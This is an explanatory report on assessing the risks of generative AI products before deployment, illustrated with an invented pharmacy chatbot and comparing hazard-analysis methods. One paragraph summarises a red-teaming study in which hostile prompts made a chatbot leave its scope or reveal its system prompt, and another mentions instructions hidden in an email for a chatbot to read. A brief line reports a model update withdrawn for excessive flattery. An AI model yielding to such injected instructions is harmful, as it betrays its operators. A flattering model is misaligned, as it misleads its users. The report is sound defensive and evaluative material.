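# Risk assessment for generative AI products: from inherent risk to the decision to deploy

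## What a product risk assessment does, and the example used here

A product risk assessment is a structured judgement, usually made before release, of how a product could hurt people, how likely and serious each harm would be, and whether the risk that remains after precautions is one the maker may reasonably impose on others. Manufacturers of machinery and medical devices have assessed risk this way for decades. Companies now apply the method to generative AI products, software that produces text, images or sound in answer to a request. The most familiar is the chatbot, which holds a written conversation with whoever opens it.

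The assessment ends in a decision to release the product, release something narrower, or hold it back. Some governments require an assessment for certain products. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, New South Wales automatically rates public-facing chatbots as high-risk if they collect sensitive personal information or influence advice, and that rating triggers privacy, security and legal reviews before deployment. Federal guidance in the United States is voluntary. The US standards agency NIST released a general framework in 2023, which *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) extended to generative AI.

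### The model and the product

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that a laboratory has trained on very large amounts of text and that produces text in reply to text. People often call the whole product "the model", which causes trouble in a risk assessment. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed several hundred academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them blur the boundary between model and system. They propose defining a model narrowly, as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes input and delivers output, and the configuration that joins the parts.

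By that definition, most of what a company adds to a model is part of the surrounding system. This includes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent with every user's message, and any database from which the software fetches documents for the model to use. It also includes filters that check incoming and outgoing messages, although a filter may contain a small trained model of its own. Similarly, under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

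A product risk assessment covers the system, the people who will use it, and the setting in which they will use it. The main reason for working at this level, given by Khlaaf (2023) in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, is that a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that nobody can list its risks, let alone rate them. Once a developer states a system's intended operating conditions, the list becomes limited enough to work on, though it is still long for a public chatbot because people can type anything into it.

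Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a product may inherit a model's risk without inheriting the safety conclusion of the model's evaluation, so the deploying company cannot simply rely on the laboratory's own safety tests. For example, a tool that writes up medical consultations can produce fluent text and still put a wrong dosage into the patient's record, a failure that a test of general writing or reasoning would not have measured. A product's access controls can also stop a model's bad output from having any consequence. The paper is a position paper by Microsoft practitioners and does not measure how often test results fail to carry over. Its argument does not depend on such measurements, because a test of one configuration is evidence about another only if someone can explain why the differences do not matter.

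### The company that supplies and the company that deploys

Often one company trains the model and another builds the product. Here, "supplier" means the company that sells access to the model, and "deployer" means the company that builds a product on it and offers that product to users.

The AI Act uses slightly different terms, defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its authority. A "downstream provider" integrates a model into a system, whoever made the model. A retailer that builds a chatbot on a rented model and runs it under its own brand seems to be all three, at least for the system, while the laboratory remains the provider of the model.

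A criminal case in Shanghai depended on this division. AlienChat, a companion app, was built on another company's language model, and in September 2025 a district court convicted two of its developers of producing obscene materials for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the model was inherently able to write sexual text and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court looked instead at what the developers had done themselves: the changes to the system prompt, the safety settings, and the design of the interaction. Chinese obscenity law is a poor guide to liability elsewhere, but any deployer might be tempted to use the same defence.

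English health care splits the duty to manage clinical risk between the manufacturers of health software and the care organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a separate standard for each. This makes sense because the manufacturer controls the design and the hospital knows its patients and staff. Practice falls well short of this. A survey of 239 NHS bodies, reported in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, covered 14,848 digital technologies in use and found that 70% lacked documented safety assurance and only 17% had full assurance. Those figures cover health technology of every kind, and missing paperwork does not prove that a product is dangerous, but without it nobody can show why the organisation decided to use the product.

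### An invented pharmacy chatbot

The following example and all its figures are fictional. A pharmacy chain plans a public text chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines and health. The chain buys a language model as a service rather than training one, so each customer's message goes to the supplier's computers, which send back the reply. There is no login. The chain expects 100,000 conversations a month.

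That volume is realistic. Loblaw, a Canadian grocery and pharmacy group, launched a health chatbot in September 2026 and said it had processed more than 100,000 questions in its first week (CP24, *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI*, 2026). The two figures are not quite comparable, because one conversation can contain several questions. Research that Loblaw commissioned helps explain the demand: 88% of Canadians had searched online for health information in the past year, and 46% were unsure whether what they found was accurate (Toneguzzi, *PC Health launches new “Built in Canada for Canadians” AI-powered health chat*, 2026).

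The invented chain's team plans three controls:

- a look-up that fetches the approved dosing leaflet for a medicine and places it before the model when a customer asks about that medicine;
- a filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it;
- routing that passes people in crisis to human help.

Of the many things that could go wrong, three hazards are enough to show how the method behaves.

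The most obvious risk is unsafe dosing advice. A customer asks how much of a medicine to take or give a child, and the chatbot gives a dose that is too high or suited to a different patient. Without a login, the chain has no record of the customer's age, weight or other medicines unless the customer types them in.

Another risk is a poor response to a suicidal user. Someone thinking of suicide may say so outright, or may ask a question about medicines that looks routine. The chatbot may miss the signs and reply as it would to anyone else. Looking up answers in approved leaflets doesn't protect against this, because even an accurate answer could be the wrong one to give this user.

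Another hazard is the exposure of health details in stored chats. Customers will describe their illnesses and prescriptions, and some will add a name or an address without being asked. The chain keeps the conversations, and someone may read them without authorization. None of the three planned controls addresses this hazard.

### Hazard, harm, risk and control

Everyday speech uses "hazard", "harm" and "risk" almost interchangeably. Risk assessors cannot, because they record each one separately.

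A hazard is a source of possible harm, described with the circumstances in which the harm would occur. For example, a team can test for and guard against "a parent asks for a child's dose and receives an adult's", but "the model makes mistakes" is too vague to assess. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, has separate terms for the source of harm, the situation that exposes people to it and the event that can cause it. For a chatbot, it is usually easier to combine these in one description. The description should also cover unintended uses that are predictable from human behaviour. For example, some suicidal people will write to a pharmacy's chatbot, even though no pharmacy offers its chatbot as a suicide helpline.

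A hazard can also exist without a malfunction. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for equating safety with a system doing what its makers intended, when safety engineers also ask what harm the intended behaviour might cause. The stored chats are an example, since the chain's software would be working as designed when it saved them.

Harm is the injury, loss or violation of rights that a person or group suffers. The ISO/IEC guide limits harm to damage to health, property or the environment, which would leave out a customer whose neighbours learn of their psychiatric prescription. Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, also includes mental, social and economic effects, and a chatbot's risk assessment needs this wider definition. A fine or bad publicity for the pharmacy chain does not count as harm here. The chain will care about both, but if it logs them alongside harm to customers, it may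 put protecting itself first.

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act and the ISO/IEC guide define it in nearly identical words. The guide also breaks likelihood into how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the harmful event then occurs, and what chance they have to avoid or limit the harm. For the dosing hazard, these are how many customers ask about doses, how often the answer is unsafe, and how often the customer notices (by reading the packet, say) before anyone takes a dose. An unsafe answer therefore does not always lead to harm. *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info* (Paola, 2026) reports a study in which two general-purpose assistants, Copilot and Gemini, gave "typically suboptimal" responses to clinical questions about medicines, though most carried a low risk of harming a patient. At 100,000 conversations a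 month, even a small share of riskier responses could be a large number.

A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, or that detects it. The ISO/IEC guide ranks controls by dependability, with design changes first, then guards, then information for the user, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. If the chain chose not to store chats, that would be a design change. The answer filter is a guard. A message telling customers to check with a pharmacist is information, which the guide does not allow to replace a design change or a guard.

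### From a list of hazards to a decision

Dowd, Kando and Crovatto, consultants who wrote about generative AI for company directors in 2024, use the example of a hotel swimming pool to explain the core of the method. A pool brings a risk of drowning. Lifeguards, locks and safety equipment reduce that risk, but some of it remains whatever the hotel does. The full sequence for the pharmacy's chatbot has seven steps.

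1. The team finds hazards, by working out who will use the chatbot, for what, and how that could end in harm.
2. It rates the inherent risk of each hazard, meaning the risk at a stated baseline before the controls under assessment count for anything. (Practitioners disagree about the baseline: Dowd and colleagues assume no controls at all, whereas the Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment* assumes that standard ones are already present.)
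3. It counts the controls, recording what each is supposed to do, whether it exists yet and what evidence there is that it works.
4. It rates the residual risk, which is what remains once the controls actually in place have had their effect.
5. Someone with the authority to do so accepts that residual risk or refuses it, judging it against the level that the organisation said in advance it would bear or impose. Acceptance means a recorded decision with a name attached.
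6. If the answer is yes, the chain deploys the chatbot, with any restrictions that the decision imposed.
7. The team reassesses when something changes, such as the model, the leaflets or the kind of customer who turns up, and when real conversations reveal a hazard that nobody had listed.

Teams rarely complete the steps in a single pass. After a refusal, the team adds a control or narrows the product, then rates the hazard again. Controls can also conflict, and the ISO/IEC guide warns against reducing one risk by creating another that is intolerable. Crisis routing, for example, can create a privacy risk, because a person who takes over a conversation with a suicidal customer will probably need to read it, including the customer's health details.

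The method combines ideas from financial auditing and safety engineering. The idea of inherent risk comes from auditors, who judge how prone an account is to misstatement before they consider the company's internal controls, and then judge how far they can rely on those controls. Safety engineers, in fields such as aviation and weapons, developed the practice of listing hazards and rating each by likelihood and severity. Khlaaf recommends that AI assessors build on the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and avoid techniques designed for hardware, which assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, so an out-of-date leaflet in the look-up exposes every customer who asks about that medicine to the same fault.

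The team keeps its results in a hazard log, also called a risk register, with one row for each hazard. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, has developers fill such a log from exercises held before deployment, among them red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Beside each hazard go its probability and the safeguards against it. The pharmacy's log also has a place for an owner, the person who must see that the controls get built and keep working, and for the decision. Before the team has done anything, a row looks like this:

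| Hazard | Harm, and who suffers it | Baseline | Inherent risk | Controls, with evidence for each | Residual risk | Owner | Decision, name and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | | | | |

If the team looks for a control and finds none, it should write "none", because an empty cell could also mean that nobody looked.

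## Hazards and how a team finds them

People filling in the first column of a hazard log often write down a cause, a failure, a threat or a harm instead of a hazard. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells a parent to give a child too much of a medicine. A cause is a reason this happened, such as an out-of-date leaflet in the look-up. A failure occurs when a part doesn't do what its designers intended, such as when the answer filter lets through a dose it should have blocked. The harm is the child's poisoning, and the hazard is that a parent asks for a child's dose and receives an unsafe one.

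The term "threat" comes from computer security, where it means a way someone could attack a system. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in an email that a company's chatbot will read. A threat can create a hazard, but a hazard can also arise without an attacker, as the dosing hazard does when a parent asks an ordinary question.

The distinctions matter because a failure can be harmless and a hazard can exist without a failure, as with the stored chats. If the filter blocks a correct answer about opening hours, it has failed, but probably nobody is hurt. A hazard is also distinct from a harm. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, describes a hazard state as one in which no loss has occurred yet but could follow, such as the minutes between reading a wrong dose and giving it.

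### Writing a hazard that someone can score

"Hallucination" is a typical weak entry because it covers both an invented opening time and an invented dose for a baby, so nobody can say how likely or severe it is for the pharmacy. Autio and colleagues prefer "confabulation", which they define as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, but that word also covers both cases.

An entry that someone can score says who does what, in what circumstances, what the system does, and who is hurt and how. Written this way, "hallucination" becomes at least three entries in the pharmacy's log:

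- A parent with a feverish toddler asks at night, when the branch is closed, how much of a liquid medicine to give. The chatbot states a dose that is not in the leaflet. The parent gives it, and the child is poisoned.
- A customer who takes a blood thinner asks whether it is safe to add a herbal remedy. The chatbot wrongly replies that the leaflet allows it. The customer takes both and bleeds internally.
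- A customer who has run out of insulin asks which branch is open on Sunday. The chatbot names one that is closed. The customer goes without insulin and falls seriously ill.

The team uses the person and circumstances in each entry to estimate how many of the 100,000 monthly conversations could involve the hazard. Testers can try to reproduce the chatbot's response and count how often it occurs, and the team rates the severity of the injury. Severity can also depend on the circumstances. For example, a wrong opening time is a nuisance for most customers but an emergency for someone without insulin.

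A team could keep splitting hazards until its log had thousands of rows. A workable rule is to split an entry only when its versions would get different ratings or need different controls. For example, the leaflet look-up might prevent an invented dose but not wrong opening hours, which leaflets don't contain, so the two errors need separate rows.

### Checklists and guided questions

The quickest way to start a log is to borrow someone else's list. Autio and colleagues name twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

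1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. loss of data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenization
7. "human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it
8. damage to information integrity, such as disinformation
9. weaker information security
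10. infringement of intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. untraceable or poorly vetted components from other companies

The list seems to cover all three of the pharmacy's hazards, but only loosely. If the chatbot correctly copies an adult dose from a leaflet and a child is given it, the error is not a confabulation. The list mentions recommendations to carry out self-harm, but the chatbot could also endanger a suicidal customer by accurately answering a routine question about medicines. A team that took the categories literally could test for confabulation and self-harm recommendations and miss these more likely versions. The list includes only risks that had evidence behind them in 2024, so it also leaves out speculative ones.

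AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) from the industry consortium MLCommons, also has twelve categories. Five concern crime or weapons: violent offences, non-violent offences, sex offences, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, sexual content, breaches of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, and specialized advice on subjects such as health. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 has over 24,000 test prompts per language, half of them kept private for the official test. Each test is one message and one reply. The prompts mainly imitate malicious or vulnerable users, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). A parent asking politely about a dose is neither malicious nor vulnerable, so a good result would be little evidence of how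 a product handles the dosing hazard.

Guided questions start from the product. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, publishes *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks*, which takes a team through the use case, its data, the model, the effect of the model's output, regulation and security, then through controls and a documented decision. The questions about data would probably lead the pharmacy's team to the stored chats, which a team worried about wrong answers could easily overlook. Several of FINOS's example risks, such as unapproved marketing language, are risks to the company, so the team would have to work out who, if anyone, each one could hurt. The answers also depend on what the team can imagine.

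### One dosing hazard, two methods

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. They divide a product into parts, or a process into steps, and list how each could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and how someone would notice it. They then score each failure for severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

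*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a text-to-image product. It covers four types of failure: a part may stop working, work only partly, go too far, or do something unintended. The same types apply to the pharmacy's answer filter, which is meant to stop unsafe doses.

| Type of failure | What the filter does | Effect on a parent asking for a child's dose | Possible cause | How the chain could notice |
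|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops working | Passes every answer unchecked | Any error by the model reaches the parent | The filter crashes and the software sends the answer anyway | An alarm when the filter stops responding |
| Works partly | Catches doses in figures but misses doses in words | The parent reads "two spoonfuls" and gives too much | The filter's rules cover only figures | Test answers with doses written in words |
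| Goes too far | Blocks correct doses as well | The parent gets no answer and guesses | The threshold is too strict | A count of blocked answers |
| Does something unintended | Deletes a warning and leaves the dose | The parent doesn't learn that the medicine is unsuitable for toddlers | The filter removes sentences that it cannot match to the leaflet | A pharmacist's review of filtered answers |

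The team would do the same for the look-up and the model, producing a list of specific faults that engineers can fix. But the method starts from a list of functions and looks for ways each one can fail. Nobody gave the chatbot the job of finding out who will take the medicine, so that job isn't on the list, and the analysts may never ask what happens without it.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use it to look for unsafe interactions, including those between parts that all work. They first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw who or what controls each part of the system, people included, and what information comes back to the controller. For each instruction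 or piece of advice, they ask when it would be unsafe, and finally they work out how that could happen.

In the dosing example, the loss is injury to a patient. The chain's medicines staff control the chatbot through the leaflets and the filter's rules, the chatbot advises the customer, and the customer decides what the patient takes. The team examines the chatbot's action of stating a dose. The chatbot receives only what the customer types about the patient, and the staff may hear of a bad outcome only if somebody complains.

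| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The chatbot does not state a dose | A parent has nobody else to ask at night, and guesses |
| The chatbot states a dose | The patient is a child, but the customer has not said so |
| The timing or order is wrong | The chatbot gives the dose first and asks about other medicines afterwards, when the customer has already left |
| The action continues too long | A parent asks about a second child, and the chatbot goes on using the first child's weight |

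Suppose a customer does not mention that the patient is a child. The look-up fetches the right leaflet, the model repeats the adult dose accurately, and the filter confirms that the answer matches the leaflet. Every part works as designed, but the child receives an adult dose. An FMEA of those parts could easily miss this hazard, though a thoughtful analyst might notice it.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, a condition the system must meet to prevent that hazard. Here the constraint might be that the chatbot must not state a dose until the customer has said who will take the medicine and how old they are, which a more accurate look-up would not ensure.

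Rismani and colleagues ran both methods on three stages of their product: preparing the training data, combining the models, and an artist's use of the result. Each method produced 47 entries across the three stages. Both found that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English ones. Only STPA found problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late. The pharmacy's equivalent would be a revised leaflet that reaches the look-up weeks after the regulator approves it. The comparison of the two methods is only illustrative, because the same lead author did all the analyses and none of the authors had ten years of experience in safety engineering.

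STPA has a reputation for taking a lot of expert labour, and its main users are in fields such as aviation. In that comparison, the lead author needed only 10 to 12 hours for each analysis of one stage. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a Google pilot on service reliability in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects. Google concluded that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pharmacy could reasonably use STPA on its few most serious hazards and less labour-intensive methods on the rest.

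### Adversarial tests, incident records and affected people

Red teaming, also called adversarial testing, is another way to find hazards. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz wrote 50 hostile prompts for a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products. They sent each prompt three times, because a language model can answer the same message differently, and initially 80% of the attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot left its operational scope, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. An unsafe dose given in answer to a polite question would probably meet none of those criteria. Testers may still find hazards nobody expected, but only if they can recognise a bad answer. The pharmacy's testers should therefore include pharmacists, and the testers should ask ordinary questions as well as hostile ones.

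Records of past incidents show that a harm can happen, which is useful when a colleague calls a hazard far-fetched. Relevant ones are hard to find, however. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that showed developers news reports of AI incidents related to their product. The developers rated this feature lower than the tool's others, complaining that some reports were irrelevant and that reading them took time. *RiskLens* (2026) presents another tool that recommends past incidents. In its study, 21 participants drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the tool, and revised the diagram if they felt their approach had changed. A changed diagram does not necessarily mean a better list of hazards. Incident records also leave out whatever nobody reported. The pharmacy chain could add its own records of dispensing errors, complaints and the questions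 customers ask at the counter.

Affected people can name losses that developers would not think of. Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who worked on image models. The artists cared about creativity, access to artistic tools and their own reputations, while the developers put more weight on efficiency, image quality and their company's reputation. The pharmacy should talk to parents, people who have been suicidal, customers who read English with difficulty, and the pharmacists who will deal with the chatbot's mistakes. Someone who has typed a question about tablets while thinking of suicide could see the three planned controls quite differently than the developers do.

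### What studies of hazard finding have measured

Recent studies have mostly tested whether a language model helps people find hazards. Farsight uses one to suggest a product's possible uses, the people affected and the harms they might suffer. Wang and colleagues tested it with 42 Google staff in varied roles, who first spent ten minutes listing the harms of one product on their own. They then practised on a second product with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with a published list of harms. Finally, they listed the harms of a third product, again on their own. On average, those who had practised with Farsight found 2.42 more harms than before, those who had used the simpler version found 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide found 0.14 fewer.

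The staff also changed how they searched. At first, most began with what the software might get wrong. After using any of the tools, more of them began with who would use the product and for what. For the pharmacy, this is how someone would think of the parent who forgets to mention a child.

On average, raters judged the added harms no more likely or severe than the harms people had found before. This is weak evidence either way, because the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

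In *Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts picked the three most important privacy risks of an invented product. Half used a worksheet, and half used the same worksheet with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts, who did not know which version had produced each report, rated the risks on a six-point scale. Relevance averaged 5.09 with the model and 4.06 without it, and severity averaged 5.46 with the model and 4.49 without it. The practitioners found the two versions about equally useful, so a team may misjudge how much a tool has helped it.

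The extra hazards a team finds with AI help may be the less obvious ones. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams working with a network of AI agents listed 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for teams without it. Both groups found 5.2 immediate consequences, but the assisted teams found more second-level consequences, which follow from the immediate ones (8.7 against 5.2), and more third-level ones (7.2 against 5.2). For the pharmacy, a child's overdose is an immediate consequence, and parents losing trust in leaflets afterwards is a more distant one. This kind of help would lengthen the log, but on this evidence it would not make the team more likely to think of the overdose.

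*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) also found that AI helped teams identify more risks. The quality of those risks was at least as high as without AI for a specialised medical product, and higher for a companion chatbot. Participants turned to the AI when they were stuck or short of time. Some also said they had become more confident in the assessment, which is good only if the list of risks has improved to match.

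Language models do worse when they work alone. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long obsolete, carry out FMEA on six consumer products, including hammers and bath toys. Product safety professionals found that it was better at brainstorming than at other tasks, but that it made some errors and its advice was often generic. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) reported weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA unaided.

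Newer models still have this problem. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often described plausible hazards but left out circumstances critical to the scenario. When classifying the risk, the best model scored 0.261 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Cars differ greatly from chatbots, but a missing circumstance would matter just as much in the pharmacy's log, where a wrong opening time looks trivial unless the analysis mentions that a customer needs insulin.

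A language model is probably most useful as a second contributor. Some practitioners in Lee and colleagues' study worried that the model's suggestions would bias them, and one deliberately wrote down their own ideas first. The pharmacy's team could do the same, then ask a model what is missing and have a pharmacist check the additions. Nobody yet knows how many injuries this would prevent, since a longer or better-rated list is only a proxy for fewer injuries.

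### Harms with no single bad answer

Some harms develop without any one moment at which the chatbot does something wrong, although the pattern for writing a hazard seems to require such a moment. Suppose a recently widowed customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot about sleeping tablets and comes back most nights for two months to talk. Every reply is accurate and kind. The customer gradually stops calling friends, cancels a doctor's appointment, and becomes severely depressed. A reviewer who read any one conversation would find nothing to correct. Excessive flattery, for which OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, is similar because a single compliment does no damage.

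Several of the methods miss a hazard like this. AILuminate's single-message tests exclude anything that depends on repeated interaction, and FMEA has no failed part to examine. Consultation helps only if people have noticed what is happening to them. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of 36 people's continued use of language models, participants ran into practical failures such as invented facts early and often. Loss of skills and reliance on the models built up slowly, and people usually recognised them only in retrospect. The team would need to interview some users more than once, months apart.

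Emotional entanglement is on NIST's list, so a team using a checklist could at least identify the subject. In STPA, analysts also consider actions that continue too long, so the entry can describe what happens over a period of time. For example, a bereaved customer with few other contacts talks to the chatbot most nights for two months. The chatbot always continues the conversation and never suggests talking to anyone else. The customer withdraws from other people, and their depression goes untreated.

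This entry is harder to score than to write because the team needs to know how many customers become dependent, and the chain counts conversations. Without a login, the chain cannot reliably tell when a customer returns, so it can neither count dependent customers nor offer them help. A login would solve that problem but would make the privacy hazard worse by attaching a name to every stored chat. The team also needs to compare how customers fare with the chatbot and without it, because, as Autio and colleagues point out, harm means making a situation worse than it would otherwise have been. A customer who would have talked to nobody may be better off with the chatbot, while one who would have called a friend may not be.

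### Hazards missing from the log

Every later step of the assessment works from the hazards listed in the log. A hazard missing from the log gets no score, which is worse than a low score because a colleague can challenge a low score. Nobody looks for a control or takes ownership of the hazard, and the person who accepts the residual risk never learns that it exists. A report that rates every listed hazard as low reads the same whether the log is complete or missing the worst hazard, and scoring the listed hazards more carefully cannot correct this.

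No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete, and Autio and colleagues acknowledge that some risks of generative AI are still unknown. A team can record which methods it used, who took part and which kinds of customer it couldn't consult, so that a reviewer knows where to look for gaps. If the team doesn't yet know how to score a hazard, it can mark it "not yet rated" instead of deleting it.

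The order of work matters too, because a team that starts from its planned controls can miss hazards that none of them address. If the pharmacy's team had begun by asking what each control was for, it would have found unsafe doses from the look-up and the filter, and suicidal customers from the crisis routing, but it would have had no reason to consider the stored chats.

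## Inherent risk: risk before which controls?

Once the pharmacy's team has listed its hazards, it has to rate each one as it would stand before the planned controls. For unsafe dosing advice, the team rates the risk from the chatbot without the leaflet look-up and the answer filter. That leaves a commercial language model whose supplier has probably trained it to be cautious about medical questions. The team could also disregard that training, the warnings on medicine packets and the laws that keep some medicines behind the counter. The rating depends on which of these controls the team disregards, and published definitions of inherent risk differ on this.

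### Four definitions

Auditors have the most exact definition. In PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the US audit regulator, inherent risk is how susceptible a statement in a company's accounts is to a material error or fraud, "before consideration of any related controls". Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls will not prevent or detect the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's checks will miss it as well. Accountants often combine the three:

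audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The standard describes audit risk only as "a function of" its parts. An appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives a version of the formula that splits detection risk into two factors, and notes that the formula omits some influences. In one example, the auditor accepts a 5% audit risk and sets inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. The auditor expects the company's controls to miss half of all material misstatements, and expects broad checks, such as comparing figures, to miss 30% of those the controls miss. The detailed tests may then miss up to 33% of the misstatements that remain, because 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33.

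The auditor works backwards from a tolerable risk to the amount of checking needed. Setting inherent risk at 100% avoids having to estimate it, and at worst the auditor checks more than necessary. A chatbot team can't do the same, because if it assumed that every conversation would end in harm, all its hazards would look equally likely. Detection risk doesn't fully apply to chatbots either, because a pharmacist reviewing last week's chats may find an unsafe dose only after the child has taken the medicine.

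Many risk managers use a broader definition, risk in the absence of any controls. The *Glossary Comparison* (2024) from the IIA, the internal auditors' professional body, defines it almost this way, as the risk factors that exist "in the absence of any management actions". COSO, a widely used framework for managing business risk, defines it more narrowly, as the risk that exists before managers take any "direct or focused actions" to change how severe it is (quoted in NIST's *Inherent Risk*). Under COSO's definition, an assessment of inherent risk could still take into account a control that nobody aimed at that risk.

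The Australian Government, with its baseline of standard controls, keeps more: the assessor leaves out only new or additional ones.

Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for quantifying information risk, proposes a fourth definition in the FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*: "The amount of risk that exists when key controls fail." This definition starts from a finished product, and someone has to choose which controls are key. A failed control can also leave more risk than having no control at all. If the chain advertises that it checks every answer and the filter then crashes, customers may trust a wrong dose more than they would have trusted one from an unchecked chatbot.

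| Definition | Controls left out | Controls that stay | What the pharmacy would rate for unsafe doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' | Those related to this risk | All others | The chatbot without the look-up, the filter or, arguably, the model's safety training |
| No controls | All | None | A product that is hard to describe, sold in a world without warnings on packets |
| Australian Government's | New or additional ones | Existing standard ones | The supplied model, plus whatever the chain requires of all its software |
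| Jones's | Key ones, which have failed | The rest | The finished chatbot on a day when the look-up and the filter don't work |

### The case against the concept

Critics have mostly attacked the "no controls" definition. Besides Jones, they include Carl Gibson, whose 2023 paper *The nonsense of inherent risk* Walter Ehrlich summarises in IRMSA's *Inherent Risk*, an article for South African risk managers. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

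1. A risk rating means something only under stated conditions.
2. Nobody ever observes a "no controls" condition, and assessors seldom specify one.
3. An inherent rating is therefore a guess.
4. A residual rating derived from the inherent rating inherits its error.

Inherent risk ratings need stated conditions. *Inherent Risk*, by the risk software company Protecht, gives the example of rating the risk that an intruder enters a building. "Without controls" could mean that the building has no guards or cameras, or that it has no doors or walls either. Two people who interpret it differently will give different ratings, even if they agree completely about the risk to any particular building. Richard Archer, a risk consultant, points out that people assessing fire risk also have to decide whether to assume that a fire brigade exists.

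The evidence on whether anyone specifies the "no controls" condition is anecdotal. In the FAIR Institute article, Jones describes asking people who use inherent risk to describe their "no controls" environment. Their descriptions have always included controls, such as personnel checks and governance. A former risk adviser to Britain's Highways Agency told Archer that people take some controls so much for granted that they struggle to imagine the world without them. Jones has a rival method to promote, but readers can try the exercise on the pharmacy's chatbot and will probably also struggle to describe it without any controls.

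It is a weaker objection that nobody has observed the condition. Engineers can estimate what would happen if a particular dam gave way, because they know which dam they mean, how much water it holds and who lives below it. An unobserved condition can support a reasonable estimate if somebody describes it well enough, so if the estimate is a guess, that is mainly because the description is missing.

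When the description is missing, ratings tend to cluster at the top of the scale. Jones imagines a financial company that rates its treasury as inherently riskier than its staff cafeteria. But with no controls at all, the cafeteria would have no refrigeration, hygiene or vetting of cooks, and people could die of food poisoning. Jones has struggled to find any business process that wouldn't count as high-risk on these terms, so the ratings would do little to help a company decide what to examine first.

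Jones, in *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, later offered a way to keep the "no controls" definition, on the grounds that the profession was unlikely to give it up. For a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, the assessor assumes that the attack is certain within twelve months and that the company never recovers, so the inherent risk is the entire value of the business. Two assessors would at least reach the same figure. But Jones concedes that many other scenarios would produce the same figure too, and suggests adding up the worst case for each type of loss instead. At the pharmacy, the dosing hazard and the suicide hazard would both be rated as a certain death, which doesn't help the team choose between them.

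The claim about inherited error follows from the arithmetic. *Belief at Risk* (2026), a proposal for measuring the risk of AI agents, calculates residual risk like this:

residual risk = (1 − control effectiveness) × risk before controls

If a control is 80% effective, the residual risk is a fifth of the inherent risk. A team that overestimates the inherent risk by a factor of three will therefore overestimate the residual risk by the same factor, however carefully it measures the control. The effectiveness figure also needs a stated baseline, because a filter that stops 80% of a well-trained model's dosing errors might stop a very different share of a cruder model's errors.

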